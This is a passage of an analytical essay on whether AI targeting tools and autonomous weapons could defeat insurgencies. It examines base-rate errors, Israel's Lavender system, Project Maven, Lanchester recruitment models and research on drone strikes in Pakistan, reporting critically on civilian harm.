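- Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict at the expense of another.

Driving ammunition to gunners at the front meets the second condition, but driving it from a factory to a port does not. The third condition concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's private feelings, but somebody still has to infer that purpose from the circumstances. A man digging beside a road at dusk may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and a camera shows only that he is digging. Nor can a camera show whether a driver knows there is a bomb in his truck. If he doesn't, the ICRC would still treat him as a protected civilian.

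Whether someone is a lawful target can also depend on timing. A villager who helps to fire a mortar one morning is a lawful target while he prepares, fires and returns, and then regains his protection. A member of an armed group whose regular job is to fight is a lawful target at any time, even when asleep. The two men may look identical that afternoon, when only the second is a lawful target. The ICRC also treats a group's recruiters and fundraisers as civilians if they do no fighting. The Israeli army (IDF) described a broader rule in a reply to the Guardian, saying that it considers anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group a lawful target, without mentioning the person's job.

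In cases of doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that software assigning suspicion scores to a whole population reverses this presumption.

A machine could apply part of the test. A man firing a mortar at a barracks is plainly taking part in the fighting, and his mortar produces a flash and fires a shell that radar can trace. An army could limit an autonomous weapon to attacking people it detects in such an act. The weapon would then make fewer mistakes, but it would not attack most insurgents, because they spend most of their time not fighting.

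### Why rare fighters mean many mistakes

The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the area who are fighters, which engineers do not control. If an imaginary system flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians, then for the same number of people scanned, it will wrongly flag more civilians in a town where few people are fighters than at a front line where most are.

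| | Town | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters among them | 2,000 (2%) | 900 (90%) |
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 810 |
| Civilians flagged | 4,900 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 99% |

The system is equally good in both places, but in the town nearly three out of four people it flags are civilians. If b is the base rate, d the share of fighters it flags and w the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

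d × b / (d × b + w × (1 − b)).

Identifying more of the fighters would hardly make the flags more reliable, because even if a system flagged every fighter in the town, only 29 percent of the people it flagged would be fighters. For nine flags in ten to be right, the share of civilians wrongly flagged would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. A manufacturer's accuracy figure from a test range full of mock soldiers is therefore a poor guide to how a weapon would perform in a town, where most people are civilians.

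A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose an analyst reviews the people the software flagged and also flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the civilians among them. That leaves 1,620 fighters and 245 civilians, so 87 percent of the remaining flags are right. But an analyst who looks at the same phone records as the software will tend to make the same mistakes.

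An army can also look only where fighters are common. If half the people who carry crates out of a weapons store at night are fighters, the same imaginary system would be correct about 95 percent of the time. But the army has to learn about the store first, so it needs informers again.

Where rebels dress like civilians, an army's reluctance to field a machine that shoots its own troops does little to prevent the machine from mistaking civilians for fighters, though some defenders of autonomous weapons rely on that reluctance. It may not restrain targeting software at all, because software that scores only the residents of enemy territory can be very inaccurate without ever listing one of the army's own soldiers as a target.

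Many armies want to avoid killing civilians, partly because these deaths may help insurgents recruit, but the error rate an army will accept varies from war to war.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender targeting software is the best-documented attempt to pick fighters out of a population. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had helped use AI to generate targets in the Gaza war. The officers are unnamed, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their account.

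Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explains the method in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Analysts supply data about a fairly small number of confirmed militants. The software looks for patterns in that data and scores everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they match. Officers then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. The technique is called positive-unlabelled learning because the software starts with some known militants and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed.

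Nobody outside the army knows exactly which data count toward a person's score. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested that a similar machine might raise a person's score for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or often changing address. None of these is an act of fighting, and people who have fled their homes also change phones and addresses, so the war would make civilians look more suspicious.

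At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. According to Abraham's report in the AI Incident Database, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people.

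That 90 percent, like the 27 percent in the imaginary town, is the share of flags that were right, and it is very good by comparison. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. That is roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, a false alarm rate of about 0.16 percent, which is some thirty times lower than in the town.

There are reasons to doubt that it held. A sample of several hundred is large enough, but the result applies only to the threshold in use at the time. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. With a looser definition of a Hamas operative, B. said, the software began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. The checkers' standard is also unclear. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas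 operatives". If the people checking the sample used the term just as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct results. Affiliation with Hamas is also a much weaker standard than the ICRC's.

B. spent about 20 seconds checking each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If half the civilians flagged in the imaginary town were women, removing them would raise the share of correct flags from 27 to 42 percent. But the check cannot catch a man marked by mistake, and B. said a common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son or an older brother.

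The army denies most of this. The IDF told the Guardian that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that it uses no AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. That account is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. According to Human Rights Watch, the officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

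The army could still be right about its written rules. Officers can be ordered to examine every name and not have time to do it, particularly if superiors were shouting at them for more targets, as B. said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

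Lavender's use probably killed more civilians as bystanders than through mistaken identity. According to Abraham's sources, the army usually bombed the marked men at home at night, with their families, because they were easier to find there. Two sources said officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually and rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. But if the sources are right about the rules, better identification would have saved relatively few people. If the army had attacked everyone on a list that was 90 percent accurate, and each attack on a real militant had killed one relative, those relatives would have outnumbered the wrongly marked men by nine to one.

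Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". Israel said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Even if each strike is more precise, a large enough increase in strikes will kill more people. Ben Daniel also says that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That is harder to accept, because an army that does not care whom it hits can bomb a city without a list of names. AI was needed more for killing thousands of suspected junior militants individually, and for presenting each attack as a separate, lawful decision.

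An autonomous weapon would usually have less information about a person than Lavender did, since a drone over a street has a camera and perhaps a phone detector, not years of surveillance records. An army could make up for this by loading a list like Lavender's into the drone. The score threshold for that list would then determine whom the drone attacked, without even the 20-second human check.

### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

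Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using software to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and other images. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson as the source for the software reaching Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017. American special forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group.

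Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the numbers of strikes and deaths, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
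| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

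The higher toll per strike is weak evidence that targeting got worse. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference between the two rates could fairly easily be chance. A few very deadly strikes could also change the average.

Looser rules could explain much of the rest. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes would likely lead to more strikes, and the first would likely also lead to more harm per strike. Because the rules changed before December 2017, some of the strikes in the "before" column took place under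 the looser rules, so the comparison probably understates their effect.

Over a longer period, the number of attacks also seems to follow policy. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports 276 American strikes or ground operations in Somalia during Trump's first term, compared with 67 under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. But Maven was in use for most of that term, so the effect of the software can't be separated from the effect of the president's policy using these totals alone.

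Maven may itself have contributed to the faster tempo, because finding more targets and striking them sooner are among the programme's aims. Even if the software left each strike as accurate as before, it could cause more deaths by making more strikes possible. The counts cannot show how many of the additional strikes were due to Maven. Airwars is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either, and looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Palantir, which makes the main Maven software, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply contains no figures.

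A strike in Syria shows more about what the software could do. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the people watching the surveillance feeds were concentrating on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that they had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was going home from his job at an olive press, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The American military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake and never released the results of a second review.

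If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside. Because it detected the vehicle in the middle of a raid, a commander had very little time to find out. Two lives would have been saved if the software had made an error and missed the vehicle.

Maven was sometimes poor even at detecting objects. Manson writes that the first models could be less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and the first models had been trained on thousands of hours of footage from there. It is impossible to tell from a single accuracy figure whether the software missed real trucks or reported trucks that weren't there, and only the second kind of error puts someone new in danger.

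### Would machines without fear or anger kill fewer civilians?

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgency, nevertheless makes the best-known humanitarian case for them. He argues that the machines only have to behave better than soldiers, who often behave badly. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. A machine has no life to protect, so it can let the other person shoot first. It would not take revenge for a dead friend or, as soldiers under stress can, ignore evidence that contradicts a first impression. It could also record what its own side does, including abuses that soldiers might cover up.

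This is a good argument about massacres and panicked shooting, but it is much weaker about identification, because a machine that has the wrong man's phone number will attack him even though it doesn't panic. Arkin himself excludes counterinsurgency, which suggests that he sees this limit too.

Lavender offers some support for Arkin, although a person still gave the order. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and pointed out that everyone there, B. included, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October. But B. also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The machine took anger out of the choice of names but not out of the war, because people still set the threshold, the number of civilians they would accept killing and the number of targets they wanted each day. Arkin's machine would likewise be more restrained than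 a frightened private, but only as restrained as the general who configures it.

Testing his case requires information that armies seldom collect or publish. For every strike, they would have to record whether software suggested the target, what score and threshold it used, how long a person looked at the evidence and which rules of engagement applied. Researchers could then compare software-assisted strikes with others in the same area and months, under the same rules. They would need total deaths as well as deaths per strike, since software might reduce deaths per strike and still increase the total by speeding up the campaign.

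The United States does not seem to keep records of whether AI was used in a strike. A strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military accepted that it had killed a civilian. An American official had said that Maven helped to find targets for that night's attacks. When investigators asked about this strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI and then that the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The American agency that runs much of Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could at least partly solve the problem by copying that notice into its strike records.

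Somebody independent would also have to count the dead, because almost any new technology would look harmless if researchers relied on the American military's count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American operations there killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the military has confirmed five.

By a standard statistical calculation, the comparison would need roughly 700 strikes with the software and 700 without it to reliably detect a fall from one harmful strike in five to one in seven. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports 106 American strikes there in 2026 up to 3 December, a record pace. Even at that pace, collecting enough strikes from Somalia alone would take more than a decade. Africa Command also stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025. Israel attacked enough targets in Gaza in five weeks for a useful study, but only its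 army could say which of them came from Lavender.

Some of the testing could be done away from the battlefield. An army could give the same old footage and phone records to software and to experienced analysts, and ask each to pick out the fighters. The records should cover people whose status later became clear, for instance from captured membership lists or careful local inquiries. Most of these people would have to be civilians, as in a real town, because a test in which half were fighters would make both the software and the analysts look far better than they are. The test could show whether software identifies people better than analysts do, but not whether it behaves better than frightened soldiers, because the analysts would not be in danger.

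## Would robots defeat an insurgency?

Planners often assume that a counterinsurgency needs at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. By this rule of thumb, which the US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 repeats, a city of a million people needs 20,000. A foreign army needs more, because it must also have units resting and training at home to relieve the ones abroad. Few governments in a civil war have that many people they can rely on, so manpower is the most obvious shortage that robots could ease.

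Many of the 20,000 would staff checkpoints, guard bridges and depots, or drive supplies. Suppose half of them are guards, and one person with cameras and remotely controlled guns can replace four guards. The government would then need 12,500 people, plus some technicians. It wouldn't need autonomous weapons for this, because one person watching four gates can still decide whom to shoot, unless attackers come to several gates at once.

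Reaching this ratio may not be enough to win, though. India had half a million men in Kashmir, a region of roughly ten million people. That was about 50 for every 1,000 residents, two and a half times the rule of thumb of 20, but they still could not tell who the militants were. Whether cheap robots would win such a war depends on how much force size matters compared with information. Military analysts have modeled this mathematically since the 1960s.

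### Numbers against hidden guerrillas

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which both sides can see and aim at each other. In his model, an army's strength is each soldier's kill rate multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. Doubling the kill rate doubles the army's strength, but doubling the army's size quadruples its strength, because it shoots twice as much and the enemy has twice as many people to kill.

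Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, changed one assumption. The guerrillas can still see the soldiers, but the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, writes the model as two equations, where B is the number of soldiers and R the number of guerrillas:

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB × (R / R₀)

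Here ρ is the rate at which each guerrilla kills soldiers, β is the rate at which each soldier kills guerrillas at the start of the fight, and R₀ is the initial number of guerrillas. The fraction R / R₀ accounts for the soldiers firing blind. Once half the guerrillas are dead, the same amount of fire kills only half as many, because there are fewer of them in the area it hits.

The two sides are evenly matched when βB₀² = 2ρR₀². If hiding did not help the guerrillas, the 2 would be a 1. If each soldier kills at the same rate as each guerrilla, an army therefore needs about 141 soldiers to match 100 guerrillas. But soldiers who cannot see their enemy will probably kill at a lower rate. If their rate is a hundredth of the guerrillas', the army needs about 1,400 soldiers, which is closer to the ratios in real counterinsurgencies. Deitchman thought those ratios would be extremely difficult to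 reduce.

Robots would help a government greatly in this model, because a factory can increase its numbers quickly and the model squares those numbers. Better sensors would help too. Kress calculates that an army equal in size to the guerrillas needs double their kill rate to match them if it can see none of them. If it can see a tenth of them, it needs a kill rate more than 65 percent above theirs, and if it can see half, less than 25 percent above. In general, Kress finds that a small increase in kill rate is worth more than the same proportional increase in information, so a government short of money might do better to buy weapons than sensors.

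But Deitchman's model leaves out civilians. In a town, a soldier who fires into the area and misses the guerrillas may well hit a civilian, whose relatives may then support the insurgency.

### When civilian deaths bring recruits

Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman added the relatives in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009), which Kress summarises in the later review. In their model, a share m of the government's fire is well informed and hits insurgents. The rest falls at random on the population, of whom a fraction f are insurgents. In the simplest version, each civilian killed brings the insurgents r new recruits. For each person the government kills, the number of insurgents then changes by

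−m − (1 − m)f + r(1 − m)(1 − f).

The first term is the insurgents killed by informed fire, the second is those killed by luck, and the third is the recruits. When insurgents are a tiny share of the population, luck hardly matters, and their number falls only if

m > r / (1 + r).

More than a third of the government's fire has to be well informed if every two civilian deaths produce one recruit (r = 0.5), and more than half if every civilian death produces one.

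This condition does not depend on the number of soldiers or robots. The table shows why in an imaginary town where 2 percent of the people are insurgents, each attack kills one person, and r is 0.5.

| | 20% informed, 1,000 attacks | 20% informed, 2,000 attacks | 40% informed, 1,000 attacks | 40% informed, 2,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents killed | 216 | 432 | 412 | 824 |
| Civilians killed | 784 | 1,568 | 588 | 1,176 |
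| New recruits | 392 | 784 | 294 | 588 |
| Change in insurgents | +176 | +352 | −118 | −236 |

If a government doubles its attacks, the insurgency grows or shrinks twice as fast, but the direction stays the same. More robots would therefore make the insurgency grow faster if 20 percent of the government's fire were informed, and shrink faster if 40 percent were.

The size of the government's force still matters because insurgents also kill soldiers, and Kress notes that even a well-informed government can lose if the insurgents start out strong enough. Robots would help such a government keep fighting while the insurgency shrinks, because it could replace the machines it loses. A badly informed government could also use robots to avoid defeat, but by the model's logic it could only contain the insurgency, not eradicate it.

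The other way is through information. Kress thinks it more realistic to let m rise with the size of the government's forces, since more people find out more, and fall as insurgents become scarcer and harder to find. In that version the government can never quite wipe out the insurgents, because when few remain, its fire becomes less accurate and drives new recruits to the insurgency. Adding forces helps to the extent that they gather information, and a soldier who talks to local people every day may gather more than a robot stationed nearby.

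An autonomous weapon that attacks only people it detects firing a mortar would kill few insurgents, but it would have a very high m, so its effect would be in the right direction. A weapon that attacks anyone carrying a long object at night would kill many more people and could easily be on the wrong side of the threshold.

### How many recruits does a death bring?

An insurgency shrinks only if the number of recruits per civilian killed, multiplied by the number of civilians killed per insurgent killed, is less than one. Abraham's sources said Israeli officers could accept 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant in Gaza. At that ratio, even if the militant were identified perfectly, the insurgency would shrink only if fewer than one in fifteen civilian deaths produced a recruit.

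*Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars* (Kress and MacKay, 2025) gives a rough estimate of m for Gaza. Israel estimated in August 2024 that it had killed 17,000 militants, and Palestinian sources put total deaths at 44,800 by that December. From these figures, Kress and MacKay estimate that about a third of Israel's fire was accurately targeted, but they warn that the figures are highly uncertain and the true share may be lower. A third happens to be exactly the threshold for r = 0.5, but r for Gaza is unknown.

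Their own model leaves out recruitment and estimates how many civilians would die before all the militants were killed. The result again does not depend on the intensity of fire. If militants were 2 percent of the population, killing all of them with a third of the fire on target would kill about 4 percent of the civilians, or roughly 80,000 people. Each 1 percent of fire that Israel switched from untargeted to targeted would reduce total civilian deaths by about 4.5 percent. Better targeting would therefore save many lives even if it did not affect recruitment, provided the army did not use it to attack more people.

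The weakest part of the Kress and Szechtman model is probably the constant r. With 20 percent informed fire and r at 0.5, the insurgency would keep growing until a sixth of the population had joined it. In a city of a million, that is about 167,000 insurgents, far more than most groups could feed or arm. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) uses more complicated curves to relate recruitment to civilian deaths. In one, recruitment rises little after a few deaths, rises sharply after more, and then levels off because the insurgents run short of people or supplies. In another, recruitment eventually falls, for instance because the communities that suffer most turn against the insurgents.

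People also join armed groups for pay, out of belief or because someone forces them to, like the boys who died fighting for a gang in Gressier. An army that never harmed a civilian would still face those recruits. The threshold is therefore a poor predictor of who will win a particular war. It is more useful as a warning to a government that is about to buy more drones when its attacks are already making enemies faster than they remove them.

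### Armies that stay in their vehicles

No government has yet fought an insurgency mainly with robots. Armoured vehicles are a useful comparison because they also protect soldiers by separating them from everyone else.

In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli counted 66 wars in which a foreign power fought insurgents. The foreign power won 72 percent of the wars before 1946 (24 wars) and 48 percent of those afterwards (16 wars). Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blamed machines for this kind of decline in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009). Nineteenth-century soldiers walked through the countryside and got much of their food from villagers, so they met local people and learned who they were, but after the First World War armies increasingly drove.

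Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, if they were occupiers, or if the insurgents had foreign support. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) describes their explanation for the effect of mechanisation. Mechanised units depend on special supplies from outside, live in isolated bases and leave them only in vehicles. They have little contact with civilians, so they cannot tell insurgents from their neighbours and have to choose between punishing whole groups and leaving the insurgents alone. An army of robots would have even less contact with civilians.

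This is plausible, but we cannot isolate the effect of vehicles from two centuries of history, because nationalism, cheap rifles, radio and foreign sponsorship of rebels spread over the same period. Governments may also send their tanks to fight the insurgencies that are already going badly. Even now, insurgents do not usually win. *Does Warfare Matter* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2017) found that irregular civil wars last much longer than other kinds but tend to end in victory for the government. Foreign powers may have become less willing to fight for that long.

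Mehrl studied conflicts between 1989 and 2016 to see whether mechanisation leads to more deliberate killing of civilians. Mehrl measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, and followed each conflict over time so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. Mechanisation had no clear relationship with the number of civilians whom governments killed, but rebels killed more civilians when the government had more armour. Mehrl's explanation is that vehicles make an army stronger but less informed, and that these two effects roughly cancel out in the army's own violence. Rebels are affected only by the army's greater strength. As they weaken, they have less to offer villagers and rely more on threats. If robots make a government stronger without making it better informed, rebels could kill more civilians for the same reason.

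The strongest challenge to Lyall and Wilson comes from Iraq. Jacob Walden and Van Wie, an American infantry officer, compared the civilian casualties caused by American and British units there from 2004 to 2008, by district and month. Mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, which probably spared hundreds of Iraqis. They call their explanation "armoured restraint". A crew behind armour can wait a few more seconds before firing, its commander can check the target first, and its gun is steadier and more accurate. Soldiers in the open have to shoot back at once, and may call in artillery.

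This argument is nearly the same as the one for using robots at the door of a dark room, but some data support it. It applies better to remotely piloted robots than to autonomous ones, because part of the restraint came from a second person who looked at the target.

Van Wie and Walden also studied Ramadi, where an American armoured brigade arrived in 2006. Insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear them out. As it gained control, it put more soldiers on foot and set up 12 outposts among the residents, who began to help it find the remaining cells. Attacks fell steadily over nine months. Local tribes were turning against al-Qaeda at the same time, so the brigade can't take all the credit. But the case does show that an army with heavy vehicles can still operate on foot. Van Wie concludes that how an army uses its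 forces matters more than how many vehicles it has.

This suggests that robots could sensibly take over the most dangerous part of the clearing, freeing soldiers to spend more time talking to residents. A government that sends those soldiers home instead will save money but lose most of the benefit. It will be tempted to do so because the savings are easier to measure than the robots' other effects.

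### What American drones did in Pakistan

From 2004 the United States used remotely piloted drones to hunt al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters in the mountains of north-western Pakistan, where it had no army on the ground. The campaign is about as close as anyone has come to fighting insurgents with only cameras and missiles from the air. Researchers who have studied it closely disagree about whether it reduced violence.

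*The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) used detailed records from 2007 to 2011 to compare weeks and districts with strikes to those without. Strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. The study found no sign of long-term effects, and its data could not show whether strikes had helped the militants recruit. Johnston and Sarbahi wrote that any reduction "appears modest in scope", in a passage quoted by The American Prospect. The CIA also did not choose at random which weeks to strike. If it struck when militants were unusually active, attacks might have fallen afterwards anyway.

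Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, examined the American drone programme in Pakistan as a whole instead of single strikes. They used details of the cooperation between American and Pakistani intelligence to work out where and when it operated. The programme was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month in the year before. The strikes did not kill enough people to account for such a large fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to insurgents' fear that a drone might be watching, which made them travel less, communicate less and stop trusting one another.

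Mahmood and Jetter (2019, final version 2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 420 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016 and used wind to deal with the problem of timing. Drones fly and aim worse in strong wind, so the weather changes the number of strikes independently of what militants are planning. If militant attacks then rise after calm days, strikes are probably the cause. They estimated that strikes increased terrorism and caused about 16 percent of it in Pakistan. The method's weak point is its assumption that wind affects terrorism only through strikes. Wind also grounds surveillance drones and may hinder militants travelling through the mountains.

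David Jaeger and Zahra Siddique tracked the exchange of violence over time and found that drone strikes affected Taliban violence in Pakistan but had no significant effect in Afghanistan. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Exploring a Link Between Drone Strikes and Retaliation* describes a study of the two countries in which whether strikes were associated with more or less violence depended partly on which Taliban faction they targeted. An average over all factions could therefore hide effects in both directions.

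Anouk Rigterink's study has the neatest design of these, though it answers a narrower question. According to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, Rigterink collected data on about 379 drone strikes from 2004 to 2015, 137 of which targeted an individual leader. Whether a strike hit or missed its target was more or less luck, so the groups whose leaders survived are a good comparison for the groups whose leaders died. Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 percent. The most likely reason is that new leaders struggle to control their men. But a miss may frighten a group as much as a hit does, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the United States had sent no drones.

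These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mir and Moore measured violence in the area beneath the drones, whereas Mahmood and Jetter counted terrorism across Pakistan. Militants who were afraid to meet in the mountains could still send a bomber to a city. The Pakistani army also launched large ground offensives during these years, which makes every estimate less certain. Most of the evidence fits a pattern in which constant surveillance suppressed insurgents nearby, while individual strikes, particularly on leaders, often provoked more violence.

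If that is right, the most useful drone against insurgents watches a lot and seldom fires. Autonomous weapons would mainly make it easier to fire often. A drone can watch a valley and frighten the people in it whether or not its software is allowed to attack.

### Can surveillance replace informers?

Mir and Moore's result is the best support for the idea that drones can do the work of soldiers who know the area. Drone cameras can watch a road all night, and after a bombing analysts can replay the footage to trace the car back to the house it came from. Cameras also avoid a problem with informants, who sometimes report a neighbour to settle a quarrel over land.

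But the area's settlements were scattered across mountains, where men who met at night or drove in convoy stood out, and the Americans also had the cooperation of Pakistani intelligence. The insurgents' mistrust of one another suggests that they feared informers as well as cameras. A suspicious car or meeting would be harder to pick out in a city, where thousands of cars set off every morning. Footage may lead the army to the right block of flats, but the army will still need someone to tell it which of the forty families includes a bomb-maker.

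Gaza is the hardest case to explain for those who believe surveillance can prevent insurgent attacks. Israel watched the territory for years with drones, towers, phone intercepts and software that scored residents, yet the attack of 7 October 2023 took it by surprise. This was partly because Israel misread signs it had collected, which should worry a government that hopes to need fewer people who can interpret intelligence.

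In War on the Rocks, a veteran of two deployments in Afghanistan compares them. On the first, the unit worked hard "but aimlessly". Its radio broadcasts hardly reached beyond the base, and residents with information had to walk up to the gate in daylight. On the second, the unit and its Afghan partners concentrated on collecting information, and tips led to the capture of men who financed the insurgents and forged documents for them, activities that don't look suspicious from above.

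Technology can also make it easier to inform on insurgents. A villager can send a message by phone without being seen near the base, if the insurgents do not control the phone network or search his phone. He will probably do so only if he believes that the government will act on the tip and protect his family. In Ramadi, soldiers who slept down the street gave residents some reason to believe this. An armed robot on the corner might do the same, and it could stay after a foreign soldier's nine-month tour would have ended. But a villager may doubt that the robot's operator will risk much for him, and he cannot speak to the robot privately to explain that the man in a photograph only shares a suspect's name.

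Surveillance will therefore work best at the beginning, against insurgents who move in groups, carry weapons openly or use their phones carelessly. Those who survive are the hardest to recognise on camera. Kress allowed for this by letting m fall as the insurgency shrank. An army that stopped talking to residents while surveillance was working well would be short of informers later, when it needed them most to find the remaining insurgents.

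### Winning by brutality

All of this assumes that a government loses by killing civilians, but some scholars think it often wins that way. In a book excerpted in Army Times as *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), Jacqueline Hazelton rejects the Western belief that governments defeat insurgents by reforming themselves and earning popular support. Hazelton argues that they win by using force, including to control civilians, and by making deals with rival elites. Hazelton describes this approach without recommending it, and writes that outsiders have to recognise how it succeeds whether or not they find the human and moral harm acceptable.

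Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki point to Guatemala and El Salvador, where brutality may have cut the insurgents off from the people who fed and hid them. In the model, this lowers r, because villagers who have fled across the border cannot join the rebels, and those who remain may be too frightened to. If r falls close to zero, almost none of the government's fire has to be well informed, and it can win by killing enough people. Robots would then be very useful to the government, because it could win with poor information and would need fewer soldiers willing to shoot villagers.

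This is the most worrying way in which robots could defeat an insurgency, and the evidence doesn't rule it out. But brutality is unreliable. The Soviet Union used a great deal of it in Afghanistan and lost. Kalyvas found that it often backfires, especially when the rebels can offer people some protection from it. A government that kills enough civilians to enrage a district but too few to empty it may get the worst result, and cheap drones make it easy to kill on that scale.

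An article in Military Strategy Magazine contrasts Chechnya, where Russia succeeded, with South Sudan, where the government's campaign failed. It concludes that the most efficient approach combines attacks on the insurgents with alliances with local elites. Russia destroyed much of Grozny, the Chechen capital, with artillery and bombs, and it could presumably have used robots instead. It then handed the hunt for the remaining rebels to the Kadyrov family and their followers, many of whom were former rebels. Russia still needed these local allies to finish the war because they knew the villages, the families and the names.

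## How would irregular forces respond, and would they have such weapons too?

Insurgents under attack from the air spread out, dig tunnels, live among civilians, or attack the bases and convoys that keep the aircraft flying. They have done all of this against piloted drones, and most of it would work against autonomous ones too. These tactics usually put more civilians in danger.

### Hiding from drones and attacking their bases

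Spreading out is the cheapest response. Fighters travel in ones and twos, in ordinary vehicles, and seldom meet. This greatly weakens the group, because fighters who cannot gather have trouble training recruits or storming a town. That probably explains much of the fall in attacks that *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* found in areas of Pakistan where American drones operated. Fighters' use of ordinary vehicles also endangers everyone else on the road. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) describes Malian army drone strikes that reportedly killed civilians, many of which hit vehicles or places of trade. State television often presents footage of the strikes as precise attacks on terrorists.

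People who survive a strike may leave the area. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *IW Weekly* (2026) describes research on twelve billion phone records from Yemen, where drone strikes set off surges of movement and calls like those after a disaster.

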